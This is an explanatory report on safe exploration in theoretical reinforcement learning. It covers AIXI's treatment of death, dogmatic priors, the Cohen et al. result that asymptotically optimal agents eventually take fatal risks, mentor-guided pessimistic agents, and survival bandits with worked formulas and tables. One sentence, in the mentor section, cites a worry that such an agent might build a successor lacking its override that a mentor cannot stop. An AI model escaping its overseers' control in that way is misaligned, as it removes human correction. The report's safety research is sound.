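Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 as a formal account of an agent that can learn any environment a computer could simulate. An environment here is a program that receives the agent's actions one at a time and returns observations and rewards, perhaps with some randomness. Its response may depend on everything that has happened, so the same situation need never come up twice. AIXI starts by giving each program a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the program's shortest description. An environment that takes 20 bits to describe starts out 1,024 times as probable as one that takes 30. AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule after every observation. It always takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward, averaged over all the programs, a calculation that no computer can carry out.

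Some programs get stuck and never return another observation, and no general method can identify them all in advance. AIXI's probabilities for the next observation can therefore add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. If the probabilities add up to 0.97, the estimated chance of dying at this step is 3 per cent. This interpretation fits the formal definition of an agent as a rule that turns a history ending in an observation into an action. If no observation arrives, the rule has no input and the agent never acts again.

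Martin and colleagues prove that a reward-maximising agent treats the missing probability exactly as if it led to a state that gives zero reward forever. Designers do not have to program this zero into the agent, because an expected value is a sum over possible outcomes, and an outcome left out of the sum adds nothing to it.

Whether zero is a bad result depends on the other rewards. If all rewards are positive, an agent that knows its environment avoids any action certain to kill it at once. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can, like the robot in the previous section that did best by driving off a ledge immediately. Adding the same amount to every reward can therefore reverse the agent's behaviour. In the untried-action example, adding one point to both rewards lowers the limit on p from 0.5 to 0.25, just as a penalty of 100 did. In general, adding c to every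 reward deters death as much as a penalty of c/(1 − γ).

A designer can avoid the problem by assigning death an explicit reward. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) also set undefined rewards to zero, but they note that other values would work, including the lowest in the agent's range. Martin and colleagues suggest that giving an agent only negative rewards could be useful, because it would destroy itself as soon as it became competent enough to do so, perhaps before it became dangerous to anyone else. They call the proposal tentative and concede that a suicidal agent would itself be a hazard.

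AIXI also has to learn how dangerous its environment is, but it can learn only from the steps it survives. Suppose an agent gives even odds to two worlds that look alike, except that one kills it with probability 0.1 at each step and the other never does. Each step it survives makes the harmless world seem more likely. The probability it assigns to the dangerous world falls from 50 per cent to 11 per cent after 20 steps, and to 0.5 per cent after 50. If the agent is in the dangerous world, its risk at the next step is still 10 per cent. Of 1,000 agents in that world, about five would survive 50 steps, and each of them would be 99.5 per cent sure that its world was harmless.

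Martin and colleagues prove that this happens to AIXI in general. While the agent survives, the weight it gives a risky environment relative to a harmless copy never rises, and its estimate of the risk of death on the path it follows tends to zero, whatever the true risk. Only its own death could be evidence for the risky environment, and it cannot learn from that. The inference still makes some sense, because if harmless and dangerous worlds were equally common, nearly all the agents alive after 50 steps would be in harmless ones.

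AIXI becomes sure that it will go on living, but this confidence covers only the actions it actually takes. In another example from the same paper, one action is always safe and the other is a jump off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it never learns whether it could survive a jump, and the worlds with and without a deadly cliff keep the same relative weight forever.

### A prior that forbids exploring

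The length of an environment's shortest description depends on the programming language. The choice of language hardly matters for pure prediction, because changing it adds at most a fixed number of errors. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that an unlucky choice can make AIXI, which acts as well as predicts, follow almost any fixed routine and never try anything else.

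They start with any computable policy, such as "do nothing". They then describe an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture of programs as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever after a single departure from it. They call this going to hell. The new prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the usual mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number. Every computable environment still has some weight, so the new prior, like the old one, formally rules none of them out.

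While the agent keeps to the policy, the hell environment and the usual mixture predict the same observations, so what it sees can't change their relative probabilities. The hell environment keeps a probability of 1/(1 + ε), which is about 99 per cent if ε is 0.01. Values in this theory run from 0 to 1, where 1 means the highest possible reward forever. Departing from the policy is therefore worth at most ε/(1 + ε), or just under 0.01, and the agent sticks to the policy as long as it expects the policy to be worth more than 0.01. The formula for the untried action gives the same answer with R = 1, no penalty and p = 0.99.

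Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior. In a task that gives a point for each correctly predicted binary digit, it can keep AIXI on a policy that gets every third digit right, though random guessing would do better. It can also keep AIXI pulling the same poor lever in a row of gambling machines, or repeating any loop that gives some reward. AIXI still learns to predict the results of its own policy correctly, but it never learns what other policies would lead to. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* extends the proof to classes of environments that exclude the mixture itself, by pairing each environment with a copy that punishes departures from the policy and has more weight in the prior.

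The effect disappears if the agent cares only about the next reward, because a threat about the future cannot deter it. It also disappears if the policy's prospects become very poor, since the agent then has little to lose.

One can object that nobody would choose such a language. Leike and Hutter agree that it is unnatural, but it is hard to say precisely why. One natural test is to count the extra bits each language needs to imitate the other. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic language needs about 7 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. The ordinary language needs roughly as many extra bits as it takes to describe the policy, which is few for a policy like "do nothing". Setting a limit on the number of extra bits doesn't settle which languages are natural either, because one must first choose a language to measure from.

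Ebtekar and Cohen note that whether AIXI avoids traps or is drawn into them depends on its prior. If the prior gives a weight of 99 per cent to an environment in which some act that is actually fatal brings the maximum reward forever, AIXI will perform that act at the first opportunity.

### A Bayesian agent that stops exploring

An agent can also stop exploring under a fairly ordinary prior that gives it no reason to fear a hell. Cohen and colleagues, whose theorem about destroyed agents is in the opening section, give an example with a few lines of arithmetic.

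The agent has two actions. Action 0 always yields a reward of 0.5. Action 1 yields 0 before some unknown step i and 1 from that step on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to action 1 always yielding 0, and probability 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each starting step i, which is 1/4 for step 0, 1/12 for step 1 and 1/24 for step 2. The discount factor is 0.9, and values run from 0 to 1 as before.

An agent that always takes action 0 gets a value of 0.5. An agent could instead try action 1 at step 0 and switch to action 0 if that fails. With probability 1/4 the trial succeeds and is worth 1. Otherwise the agent earns nothing at step 0 and 0.5 per step afterward, which is worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The expected value is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, which is more than 0.5, so a rational agent explores at the start.

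Suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets no reward. This rules out every starting step up to 100, and the probability that action 1 never gives a reward rises to 102/103. Any further trial is worth at most (102/103) × 0.45 + 1/103, or about 0.455, which is less than 0.5. Waiting does not help, because action 0 gives no information about action 1. The agent therefore never explores again, and if action 1 starts to give rewards at step 200, the agent gets half the reward it could from then on. The same calculation rules out further trials after a failure as early as step 9.

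The agent here risks only a single step's reward. If a trial could also kill it, exploring would be worth even less. Cohen and colleagues think an agent can reasonably decide at some point that more exploration isn't worth the risk, and this seems right. But an agent that stops exploring isn't guaranteed to find the best policy, and theorists have looked for agents with that guarantee.

### What it means to be optimal in the end

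The usual guarantee compares two values. One is V(h), the expected discounted reward of the agent's own policy from its current history h onwards. The other is V*(h), the value of the best possible policy from the same point for someone who knows the environment. Tor Lattimore and Hutter defined two standards in 2011:

- An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, V*(h) − V(h) tends to zero with probability 1.
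- An agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the average of that difference over all the steps so far tends to zero with probability 1.

Suppose a player chooses at each step between a machine that pays out with probability 2/3 and one that pays out with probability 1/3. If the player picks the worse machine at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, it makes 100 mistakes in the first 10,000 steps. That is 1 per cent, and the share keeps shrinking, so the player meets the weak standard in this environment. It fails the strong standard because the loss at each of those steps does not shrink.

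Both standards evaluate an agent only from its current situation, so an agent stuck in a trap can count as optimal. Leike and Hutter had doubts about the weak standard in 2015, partly for this reason and partly because BayesExp, an agent that meets it everywhere, must take exploratory actions that it estimates are very likely to lose reward or be dangerous.

Lattimore and Hutter had shown that no deterministic agent can meet the strong standard in every computable environment, but for some years nobody knew whether a randomised one could. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) proved that a randomised agent called Inq does, provided that it does not become more and more far-sighted with age. At each step, Inq considers expeditions of every length and calculates how much it expects each to change its beliefs about which environment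 it is in. The more it expects to learn from an expedition, the more likely it is to take the next step of it, up to a cap that is lower for longer expeditions. Because there is only a finite amount to learn, the chance of exploring falls to zero over time.

Randomness helps because an agent can explore less and less often without ever stopping. If it explores with probability 1/t at step t, the expected number of explorations is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proves that the agent AIQI meets the strong standard to within a margin ε.

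### Why such an agent must try everything

Cohen and colleagues prove that meeting either standard in every computable environment is dangerous. If an agent meets the strong standard, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. If that event is the agent's destruction, the agent is either destroyed or, in their word, "incapacitated".

The theorem assumes that the true environment satisfies a condition called No Heaven. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the condition requires the agent's value to eventually stay below some fixed number less than 1. The environment may still give the highest reward infinitely often, as long as rewards do not keep staying close to the highest throughout the stretch of future that the agent cares about. Without this assumption, an agent that was already receiving nearly perfect rewards could stop exploring and lose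 nothing.

An event is accessible infinitely often if the agent keeps returning to some recognisable situation where a fixed, computable plan would cause the event within a fixed number of steps with at least some fixed probability ε. Suppose the cart keeps returning to the icy patch from the opening section, where each crossing has a 1 in 100 chance of throwing it over the side. Destruction is then accessible infinitely often, with "cross the ice" as the plan and ε = 0.01.

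Most of the proof is devoted to showing that the agent carries out the plan infinitely often. Suppose that a crossing takes one step, and that the cart crosses three times and never again, although it keeps coming back to the ice. A second environment could match the true one exactly until the fourth crossing and then give the highest reward forever. It is computable too, because a program can run the true environment, count the crossings and switch over at the fourth.

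Since the cart never makes a fourth crossing, it sees and does the same things in both environments. In the second, each time it reaches the ice, it could get a value of 1 by crossing. Under the No Heaven assumption, its actual value stays below 1 by some margin. The gap between V* and V therefore does not shrink to zero, so the cart is not asymptotically optimal there. This contradicts the assumption that it is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, so it cannot have stopped after three crossings. The same argument rules out stopping after any other number.

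For a crossing of several steps, the argument applies once to each step. Suppose the crossing takes two steps. By the same argument as before, the cart must take the first step infinitely often. Each time, it is one step short of a complete crossing, and that last step is worth 1 in an environment that starts giving reward after the next complete crossing. The cart must therefore take the last step infinitely often as well. For an agent that meets only the weak standard, the proof works if the cart returns to the ice in a positive fraction of all its steps. Otherwise, the effect of the missed opportunities on the average would shrink to zero.

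The final step uses the opening section's argument that endless crossings are fatal. Each crossing multiplies the cart's chance of survival by at most 1 − ε, which is 0.99 here, so infinitely many crossings reduce that chance to zero. The cart can survive only if it eventually loses the opportunity to cross.

AIXI also gives some weight to the environment where the reward comes after the fourth crossing, but it can ignore that environment because it acts on a weighted average and the weight is tiny. An agent with a guarantee for every environment can't dismiss any possibility forever just because it is improbable. Cohen and colleagues say that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he couldn't settle the question and might be missing out on a great deal.

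Allowing a small margin of error probably does not solve this problem. If an agent only has to come within ε of optimal, the same argument seems to hold wherever its value in the true environment stays more than ε below 1, because the gap in the mimicking environment is then still larger than ε. The argument would apply to AIQI if AIQI's guarantee covers the mimicking environments.

### How much the theorem covers

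The theorem doesn't set a time by which the agent must die. Suppose an agent takes a 1 per cent risk of death with probability 1/t at step t. It takes the risk infinitely often, so it is certain to die eventually, but its chance of surviving the first 10³⁰ steps is about one half. At a million steps per second, those steps would take more than a million times the age of the universe. An agent that meets the standard in every computable environment can't in general rely on such a simple schedule, but the proof doesn't establish how soon it must take its risks.

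Cohen and colleagues ran approximate versions of Inq, BayesExp and a third asymptotically optimal agent, based on Thompson sampling, on a ten-by-ten grid. Each cell had a 20 per cent chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The agents explored until they fell into traps, which happened quickly. This was a harsh test, however, because there were so many traps and the agents started with no information about where the traps were.

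"Incapacitated" covers more than the word suggests. The definition includes deliberate attempts, so the edge of the track stays accessible as long as the cart could drive over it if it tried. The edge becomes inaccessible if the cart breaks down permanently far away from it, but also if someone builds a wall there, even though most people would call that cart protected. Cohen and colleagues accept that the word does not suit a chess program that has no means of destroying itself. They argue that it does suit an advanced agent in the real world, such as a person or an autopilot, because anyone who can do much can also harm themselves. They observe that staff in mental hospitals know a pen is enough. This argument is plausible for an agent that is supposed to act freely, but it concerns the real world and is not part of the proof.

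A designer may also have reason to rule out some environments. The proof depends on the guarantee covering an environment that behaves normally for three crossings and turns into paradise at the fourth. If the designer knows that the ice behaves the same way every time, the guarantee need not cover that environment, and the agent can stop crossing once it has learned the risk. An ergodic environment has no paradise of this kind, because the agent could always leave it. Leike and Hutter note that a Bayesian agent that becomes ever more far-sighted does meet the strong standard in the class of ergodic Markov decision processes, but no mistake is fatal in those environments.

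Cohen and colleagues reply that the real world is neither ergodic nor made up of a manageable number of states that the agent can fully observe. Their theorem covers any agent that cannot exclude a computable environment in advance. If it applied only to small, well-behaved models, they say, one could hope that the difficulty would fade as the technology improved. In practice, designers do exclude some environments in advance, and most of the methods in the rest of this report rely on their doing so.

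### Leaving the exploring to others

One could also give up asymptotic optimality. In the comments on *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a post on the forum LessWrong that presented the result, Wei Dai asked why the paper did not simply recommend Bayesian optimality instead. The paper ends by calling for more theory about the "parenting" of artificial agents, and the answer in the thread was that the simplest kind of parenting would consist of helping a Bayes-optimal agent. This seems right as far as it goes. A Bayesian agent can decline a bad risk, but the dogmatic prior shows that its judgement is only as good as the beliefs it starts with, and a parent could correct those.

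Cohen and colleagues use "parenting" in roughly the sense it has for human children. Parents arrange a child's surroundings so that nearly every mistake is recoverable, accepting the risk of a broken arm but not a broken neck. By the time the child is on its own, it should know enough to recognise which unknowns are too dangerous to investigate. The post's blunter practical advice is to have a person or some other trusted entity do the exploring, because exploration isn't safe. The paper includes an agent called Mentee that works this way.

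Ebtekar and Cohen start from the same premise, that an agent in a fully general environment cannot guarantee its own safety. Their 2026 paper describes a version of AIXI with one or more mentors and a deliberately pessimistic prior. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers a reward of −L possible, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, it could lose far more from a change than it could gain. Whenever its best available policy has an expected value of −1 or less, it hands control to a mentor.

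If the agent assigns probability q to receiving −L forever from now on, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)q. With L = 999, a probability of 0.002 (1 in 500) lowers this bound to −1, which is enough to make the agent stop acting for itself.

The proof of safety reverses the argument about the mimicking environment. For any event that has never happened, such as the cart going over the edge, the agent considers an environment that behaves like the true one until that event and gives a reward of −L forever afterwards. The agent has no evidence against this environment, since the event has not happened yet, and gives it more weight if a short program can recognise the event. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is at least 2^(K + C), where K is the length in bits of that program and C is a constant, the agent will never bring the event about before one of its mentors does. If L is larger,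 the agent also needs to have seen the event more often before it will bring it about itself.

Each extra bit in the description of a danger doubles the L that the guarantee requires. A danger that takes 30 bits to describe requires an L of about a billion times an unknown constant. A larger L makes the agent more cautious about everything, and the paper's upper limit on how many steps the agent may have to hand over for safety grows in proportion to L.

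Instead of optimality, Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor on nearly all steps. The agent hands control to its mentors at random times to learn what they can do, and these handovers become longer but less frequent. The mentors' share of the time falls very slowly: on the theorem's schedule, with a discount factor of 0.99, they would still be in charge about 70 per cent of the time around the millionth step, 26 per cent around the billionth and 4 per cent around the trillionth. Like asymptotic optimality, this guarantee compares policies from the agent's current position, so it would hold even if the agent were in a trap. The case that the agent will avoid traps therefore rests on the safety theorem and the mentors' good sense.

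The pessimistic prior applies to good novelties as well as bad ones. It may prevent the agent from achieving a result that takes more skill than any mentor has, for the same reason that it prevents the agent from driving off the edge. The agent is also incomputable, like AIXI, and Ebtekar and Cohen have yet to test an approximation. They also worry that the agent might build a successor that lacks the override and that a mentor might be unable to stop.

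## Exploring with a budget that can run out in the survival bandit

In the survival bandit, the run ends when the agent's budget reaches zero. Unlike the agents in the previous section, this agent knows what would end its run and lacks only the odds of each option. The problem is simple enough that theorists can calculate the exact chance of ruin for many policies and prove how far any policy can reduce it.

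A bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), is a repeated choice among a fixed set of options that pay out at random, with odds that are unknown but never change. In each round the agent picks one option, receives its payoff, and learns nothing about the others. In an ordinary bandit no mistake ends the run, and the total that good algorithms lose compared with always picking the best option grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds.

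Perotto, Bourgais and colleagues (2019), in *Open Problem: Risk of Ruin in Multiarmed Bandits*, proposed a version of the bandit problem in which the agent starts with a budget that grows with each gain and shrinks with each loss, and must stop for good if the budget runs out. They asked how to define regret in this problem, whether guarantees for older bandit problems still hold, and what method an agent should use. *The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) gives answers for payoffs of −1, 0 and 1. Its main example is a medical trial that compares treatments on one patient after another, where an ethics committee decides beforehand how much total harm would stop the trial. Another is an investor who reinvests her winnings and has to stop when her money is gone. In both cases the budget B is much smaller than the number of rounds T, so a few bad choices at the start can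 end a run that would have earned a great deal.

### What it costs not to know the odds

Suppose that each time an agent plays an option, it gains one unit with probability p and loses one unit with probability q. Let r be the probability that an agent that keeps playing will ever fall one unit below where it started. Either it loses the first round, with probability q, or it wins and must then fall by one unit twice, so r = q + pr². The solutions are 1 and q/p, and r is q/p if p > q and 1 otherwise. An agent with B units must fall by one unit B times to go broke, so when p > q its probability of ruin is (q/p)^B. Rounds with no gain or loss delay the outcome but do not change the formula. The formula assumes that play can go on forever, which is a good approximation for long runs.

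With p = 0.55, the ratio q/p is 0.818, and an agent with 10 units goes broke with probability 0.13. If there is also a second option that wins only 45 per cent of the time, and the agent cannot tell which is which, one cautious plan is to set aside five units for each option and stop playing an option when its five units are gone. The agent then goes broke only if both reserves run out. The losing option's reserve is certain to run out if the agent keeps playing it, and the good option's runs out with probability 0.818⁵, or 0.37, so the chance of ruin is almost three times what it would be if the agent knew which option was better.

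The agent could also divide its budget unequally.

| Units for the first and second option | Ruin if the first is the good one | Ruin if the second is the good one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0.13 | 1 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 3 and 7 | 0.55 | 0.25 |

The two probabilities in each row multiply to about 0.13, so an agent that lowers its risk in one case raises it in the other by the same factor.

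The added risk from not knowing which option is good grows quickly with the number of options. Suppose there are eight options, only one of which wins 55 per cent of the time, and the agent has 80 units. If it knew the good option, its probability of going broke would be about one in ten million. If it doesn't know and sets aside 10 units for each option, the probability is again 0.13.

### The safest option may not pay best

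When every round ends in a win or a loss of one unit, the option that wins most often is the safest and also has the highest average payoff. Riou and colleagues allow a payoff of zero because the safest option can then differ from the one with the highest average payoff. For example, suppose option A wins with probability 0.10 and loses with probability 0.02, while option B wins with probability 0.60 and loses with probability 0.40. Option A earns an average of 0.08 units per round and option B earns 0.20. With a budget of 5, the probability of ruin is 0.2⁵, or about 0.0003, for option A and 0.667⁵, or about 0.13, for option B.

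An agent that knows these odds does best to use both. The table compares three policies over 20,000 rounds.

| Policy | Probability of ruin | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Always the quiet option | 0.0003 | 1,600 |
| Always the busy option | 0.13 | 3,470 |
| Quiet until the budget reaches 17, then busy | 0.001 | 3,980 |

The third policy spends about 150 rounds building up its budget. It earns 18 fewer points than it would by playing the busy option throughout those rounds, but it almost removes the risk of ruin. If the policy switches only once in a run of this length, it does best to switch at a budget of 17. In a run of two million rounds, ruin would forfeit more reward, and the best switching point is 29.

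An agent that doesn't know the odds of each option has to learn them by experimenting, and its first experiments are the most dangerous because its budget is smallest then. Riou and colleagues therefore describe the survival bandit as a dilemma of exploitation, exploration and exploitation. The agent begins with whatever looks safe, explores once its budget is large enough, and then settles on the option with the highest reward.

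### A limit that applies to every policy

Setting aside a reserve for each option may look like a crude way to use a budget, since a cleverer policy could shift units between options as results come in. Riou and colleagues prove that no such policy is better in every environment. Choose any positive shares α₁, α₂, … that add up to 1, one for each option, and calculate

(q₁/p₁)^(α₁B) × (q₂/p₂)^(α₂B) × …,

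replacing any ratio above 1 by 1. This is the probability of ruin for an agent that divides its budget in those proportions. If some policy has a lower probability of ruin than this in one environment, it has a higher one in another. The theorem leaves out options that never lose, because an agent that has one, and enough budget to find it, need not run any risk.

The proof begins with an environment in which every option loses on average. Any policy eventually loses its whole budget there, perhaps 6 units on the first option and 4 on the second. Now suppose the first option is good but has a run of bad luck. As long as its results look like those of a losing option, the policy cannot distinguish the two cases and loses its budget in the same proportions.

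Through bad luck, an option that wins 55 per cent of the time can look like a losing one in many ways. The most probable, per unit lost, is that it wins only 45 per cent of the time, with its chances of winning and losing swapped. The probability of this is multiplied by q/p, or 0.818, for each unit lost. Multiplying these probabilities across the options gives the bound. The argument is exact only in the limit of large budgets, but it extends to small ones. An agent with 1,000 units could treat them as 100 separate budgets of 10 and use the same policy on each in turn, so a policy that beat the bound everywhere with 10 units would also beat it with 1,000.

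No policy has the lowest risk in every environment, so Riou and colleagues look for one that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that any policy that does better in one environment does worse in another. For the risk of ruin, every division of the budget that gives each option some of it is Pareto-optimal. Divisions of 7 and 3, 5 and 5, and 3 and 7 all qualify, so Pareto optimality does not determine how the agent should divide its budget. Equal shares are the natural choice for an agent with no prior information, but an agent with some reason to trust the first option can give it more.

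The same difficulty affects winnings, since for any policy there is an environment in which another policy earns more by an amount proportional to T. A policy that survives with probability 0.63 instead of 0.87 loses a fraction of its potential earnings that does not shrink as the run gets longer. In an ordinary bandit, the agent's regret per round shrinks to zero, but no policy can achieve this in every environment of the survival bandit. The 2019 question about how to define regret therefore has to be answered by comparing policies with each other instead of with a perfectly informed agent.

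### EXPLOIT and what it fails to earn

Riou and colleagues call a policy EXPLOIT if it keeps a separate account for each option. The agent divides its initial budget among the accounts, records each option's gains and losses in that option's account, and may play an option only while its account is above zero.

All EXPLOIT policies with the same initial shares have the same probability of ruin, whatever order they play the options in. Each option's payoffs can be treated as a list written in advance, which the agent reads one entry at a time. Whether an account ever reaches zero depends only on its own list. The agent is ruined when all the accounts are empty, and the lists are independent, so the probability of ruin is the product of the probabilities for the separate accounts. This product equals the bound, so every EXPLOIT policy is Pareto-optimal for the risk of ruin. With equal initial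 shares, one such policy is to play whichever option has the highest total winnings so far.

Since the order of play does not affect the risk, the agent can choose the order to earn more. EXPLOIT-UCB does this by applying a standard algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound) to the options whose accounts are still above zero. UCB plays the option with the highest plausible average payoff, which it calculates as the option's average payoff so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the agent tries the option more often. Over long runs, no other EXPLOIT policy with the same accounts earns more.

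EXPLOIT-UCB can still earn much less than it might, because early bad luck can permanently rule out the option with the highest average reward. Suppose an agent divides 10 units equally between the quiet and busy options. The busy option's share runs out with probability 0.13. From then on, the agent can play only the quiet option and earns 0.08 units per round instead of 0.20, even if its total budget grows to thousands. Its average over all runs is about 0.184 per round. A policy that had the same risk of ruin but always ended up with the busy option would average almost 0.200, or about 320 units more over 20,000 rounds.

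The separate accounts depend on payoffs being whole numbers. If a payoff can be any amount between −1 and 1, an account can go from just above zero to nearly −1, and the other accounts have to cover the difference. In this case, Riou and colleagues stop playing each option slightly earlier. They still prove a bound, but they can show only that EXPLOIT does as well as the bound allows if it has up to K + 1 extra units of budget, where K is the number of options. This extra amount is negligible with a budget of 1,000 but not with a budget of 9.

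### Refilling the accounts

EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE removes the permanent ban. It begins as EXPLOIT-UCB with the original budget B. When the total budget exceeds nB², where n is a number the designer chooses, the agent treats nB² as a new starting budget and divides it equally among all the options, including those it had given up. It does so again at 2nB², 3nB² and so on. (Despite the name, the steps are equal.)

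With a budget of 9, three options and n = 10, each option starts with 3 units. The first refill comes at 810 units and gives each option 270. That is enough for the agent to retest an option that lost its first 3 units through bad luck, and if the option is in fact bad, the agent can find that out without running out of budget.

The refills add hardly any risk. In the earlier example, where one option wins 55 per cent of the time and the other 45 per cent, an agent with 10 units goes broke with probability 0.37 under EXPLOIT. With n = 1, the first refill comes at 100 units and gives the good option an account of 50, which runs out with probability 0.818⁵⁰, or about 0.00004. Later accounts are larger. In general, if p is the probability of ruin under EXPLOIT, all the refills together add at most p^(nB)/(1 − p^(nB)).

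When the agent survives, its average winnings per round approach those of the best-paying option. Its total over a long run is therefore about (1 − p) × μ × T, where μ is that option's average payoff. Riou and colleagues prove that the method is Pareto-optimal for winnings if n grows with the length of the run, for example as log T. With a fixed n, it falls slightly short because the extra risk from the refills never quite disappears.

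Setting n to log T requires the agent to know the length of the run in advance. Knowing this helps because an agent whose budget is larger than the number of rounds left can no longer go broke and may explore freely. The length of the run also affects when the agent should stop playing safe, as with the switch at 17 units for 20,000 rounds and at 29 for two million. Riou and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that a policy that doesn't use the length of the run cannot be Pareto-optimal for winnings.

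### What the simulations found

In their main experiment, Riou and colleagues gave the agent a budget of 9 and three options for up to 20,000 rounds. The first option won with probability 0.5 and lost with probability 0.4, which gave it the highest average reward. The second won with probability 0.1 and lost with probability 0.05, which made it the safest. The third won with probability 0.4 and lost with probability 0.6. They compared their methods with UCB and with Thompson sampling, which chooses each option with roughly the probability that it is the best, given the results so far. They ran each method 200 times.

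| Method | Runs that ended in ruin | Average number of rounds played |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 30% | 14,030 |
| UCB | 10% | 18,012 |
| EXPLOIT-UCB | 5.5% | 18,907 |
| EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE, n = 1 | 8% | 18,408 |
| EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE, n = 10 | 4.5% | 19,106 |
| EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE, n = 100 | 7.5% | 18,508 |

By the formula, accounts of 3 units each should lead to ruin in 0.8³ × 0.5³ × 1, or 6.4 per cent, of runs. All four methods with separate accounts came close to this, and the differences among them could be chance, since 4.5 per cent is nine runs and 8 per cent is sixteen. Thompson sampling is among the best methods for ordinary bandits, but its randomness made it do far worse here. The version with n = 10 also earned the most. EXPLOIT-UCB rarely exhausted its budget but often spent the whole run on an inferior option, so it earned about as little as Thompson sampling.

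Results varied greatly with the odds and the budget in five further tests, three with a budget of 9 and two with a budget of 30. With a budget of 30 and fairly favourable odds, only Thompson sampling went broke, in 1 per cent of runs, and it still earned the most. Caution only reduced the other methods' earnings. When the two better options did little more than break even, earning 0.04 and 0.01 units per round, a budget of 9 ran out in 75 per cent of runs with Thompson sampling, 57 per cent with UCB and 40 per cent with EXPLOIT-UCB. UCB still earned about as much as the refilling method because it avoided the third option, which lost money. Separate accounts forced the agent to spend something on that option.

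However, the results for EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE do not fit the algorithm as written. In the near-break-even test, the formula gives a 40 per cent probability of ruin, and the refills should add well under 0.1 of a percentage point. EXPLOIT-UCB matched this figure, but the three refilling versions went broke in 52 to 56 per cent of runs, too many to be chance. With n = 100, the first refill should come at 8,100 units. The best option in the main experiment earns only about 2,000 in a whole run, so this version should behave exactly like EXPLOIT-UCB, but Riou and colleagues report that it clearly earned more in a very similar test. Their program may have refilled the accounts earlier than the published rule does. The proofs do not depend on the simulations, but the simulations are weak evidence of how the published method performs in practice.

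Other researchers have looked for rules that survive well in simulations, without proving that they will. In *Simple Modification of the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm by Generalized Weighted Averages*, Manome, Shinohara and Chung (2023) change how UCB combines an option's average payoff with its exploration bonus. One parameter sets the weight of the bonus, and another sets the type of average. They tuned both on ordinary two-option bandits, where the best setting gave the bonus a weight of 0.21. They then tested the rule on survival bandits with 8, 32 and 128 options. In each bandit, one option won 55 per cent of the time and the rest won 45 per cent, and the budget was 10 units per option. Over 10,000 runs at each size, their rule had a higher survival rate than UCB, two variants of UCB and Thompson sampling.

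Manome and colleagues did not include EXPLOIT, but the formula gives its result without a simulation. EXPLOIT would go broke in 13 per cent of runs at all three sizes, because the losing options' accounts are certain to run out and only the good option's 10 units matter. A rule that pools its budget may do better when there is one good option and many equally bad ones. If so, the theorem implies that it must do worse in some other environment, but nobody has worked out which environments those are for this rule.

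### Budgets that only shrink

Most research on bandits with budgets concerns bandits with knapsacks, a different problem from the survival bandit. The agent has a stock of one or more resources, every play uses up some of them, and play stops when any resource is gone. Rewards never refill the stock. A robot with 100 units of charge that uses one or two per experiment will carry out between 50 and 100 experiments, however badly they go. In a survival bandit, rewards change the budget, so an agent that starts with 100 units may run out after 100 rounds or play until the end.

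Because stopping is certain in the knapsack problem, the agent only has to get as much reward as it can from each unit of its stock. Researchers usually assume that the stock is large, in proportion to the planned length of the run, so the agent can use a small part of it to explore and make up the loss later. In the simplest version, with a single resource, the reward lost to learning grows only with the logarithm of the stock. Like this stock, a budget counted in crashes never grows back.

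A survival bandit can be partly rewritten as a knapsack problem by treating time as a second resource. Riou and colleagues explain that the known guarantees for knapsack problems still do not apply, because they rely on every option using up resources on average, while an option worth playing in a survival bandit adds to the budget on average. A 2022 result by Kumar and Kleinberg allows resources to grow, but only if the agent has an option that earns nothing and reliably adds to every resource. Such an option would serve as a backup policy whenever the budget ran low, but a doctor comparing two untested drugs doesn't have one.

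Perotto and colleagues also asked whether the problem reduces to a risk-averse bandit, in which the agent looks for the option with the best balance of average payoff and risk, measured, for example, by the average minus some multiple of the variance. A fixed measure of this kind ranks the options in the same order whatever the agent's budget, but in the example of the quiet and busy options, an agent with 5 units should play one and an agent with 50 should play the other.

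### Putting a price on ruin

So far, ruin has mattered only because the agent loses its remaining budget and any future earnings. A designer may consider ruin worse than that, since a failed trial harms patients and a bankruptcy harms creditors. *Gambler Bandits and the Regret of Being Ruined* measures a policy by its ordinary regret plus the expected loss from ruin. A more direct method is to subtract w points from the agent's winnings if it goes broke, much like the termination penalty for a robot on a shelf.

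The right size of w then depends on the length of the run. Suppose an agent with 5 units must play either only the quiet option or only the busy one. Over 100 rounds, the busy option earns about 10 points more and adds 13 percentage points to the risk of ruin, so a w of about 80 makes the two equal. Over 20,000 rounds, the busy option earns almost 1,900 points more, and w has to be about 14,000 to make them equal. A designer who tunes w on short test runs and then runs the agent for much longer will get a bolder agent than intended.

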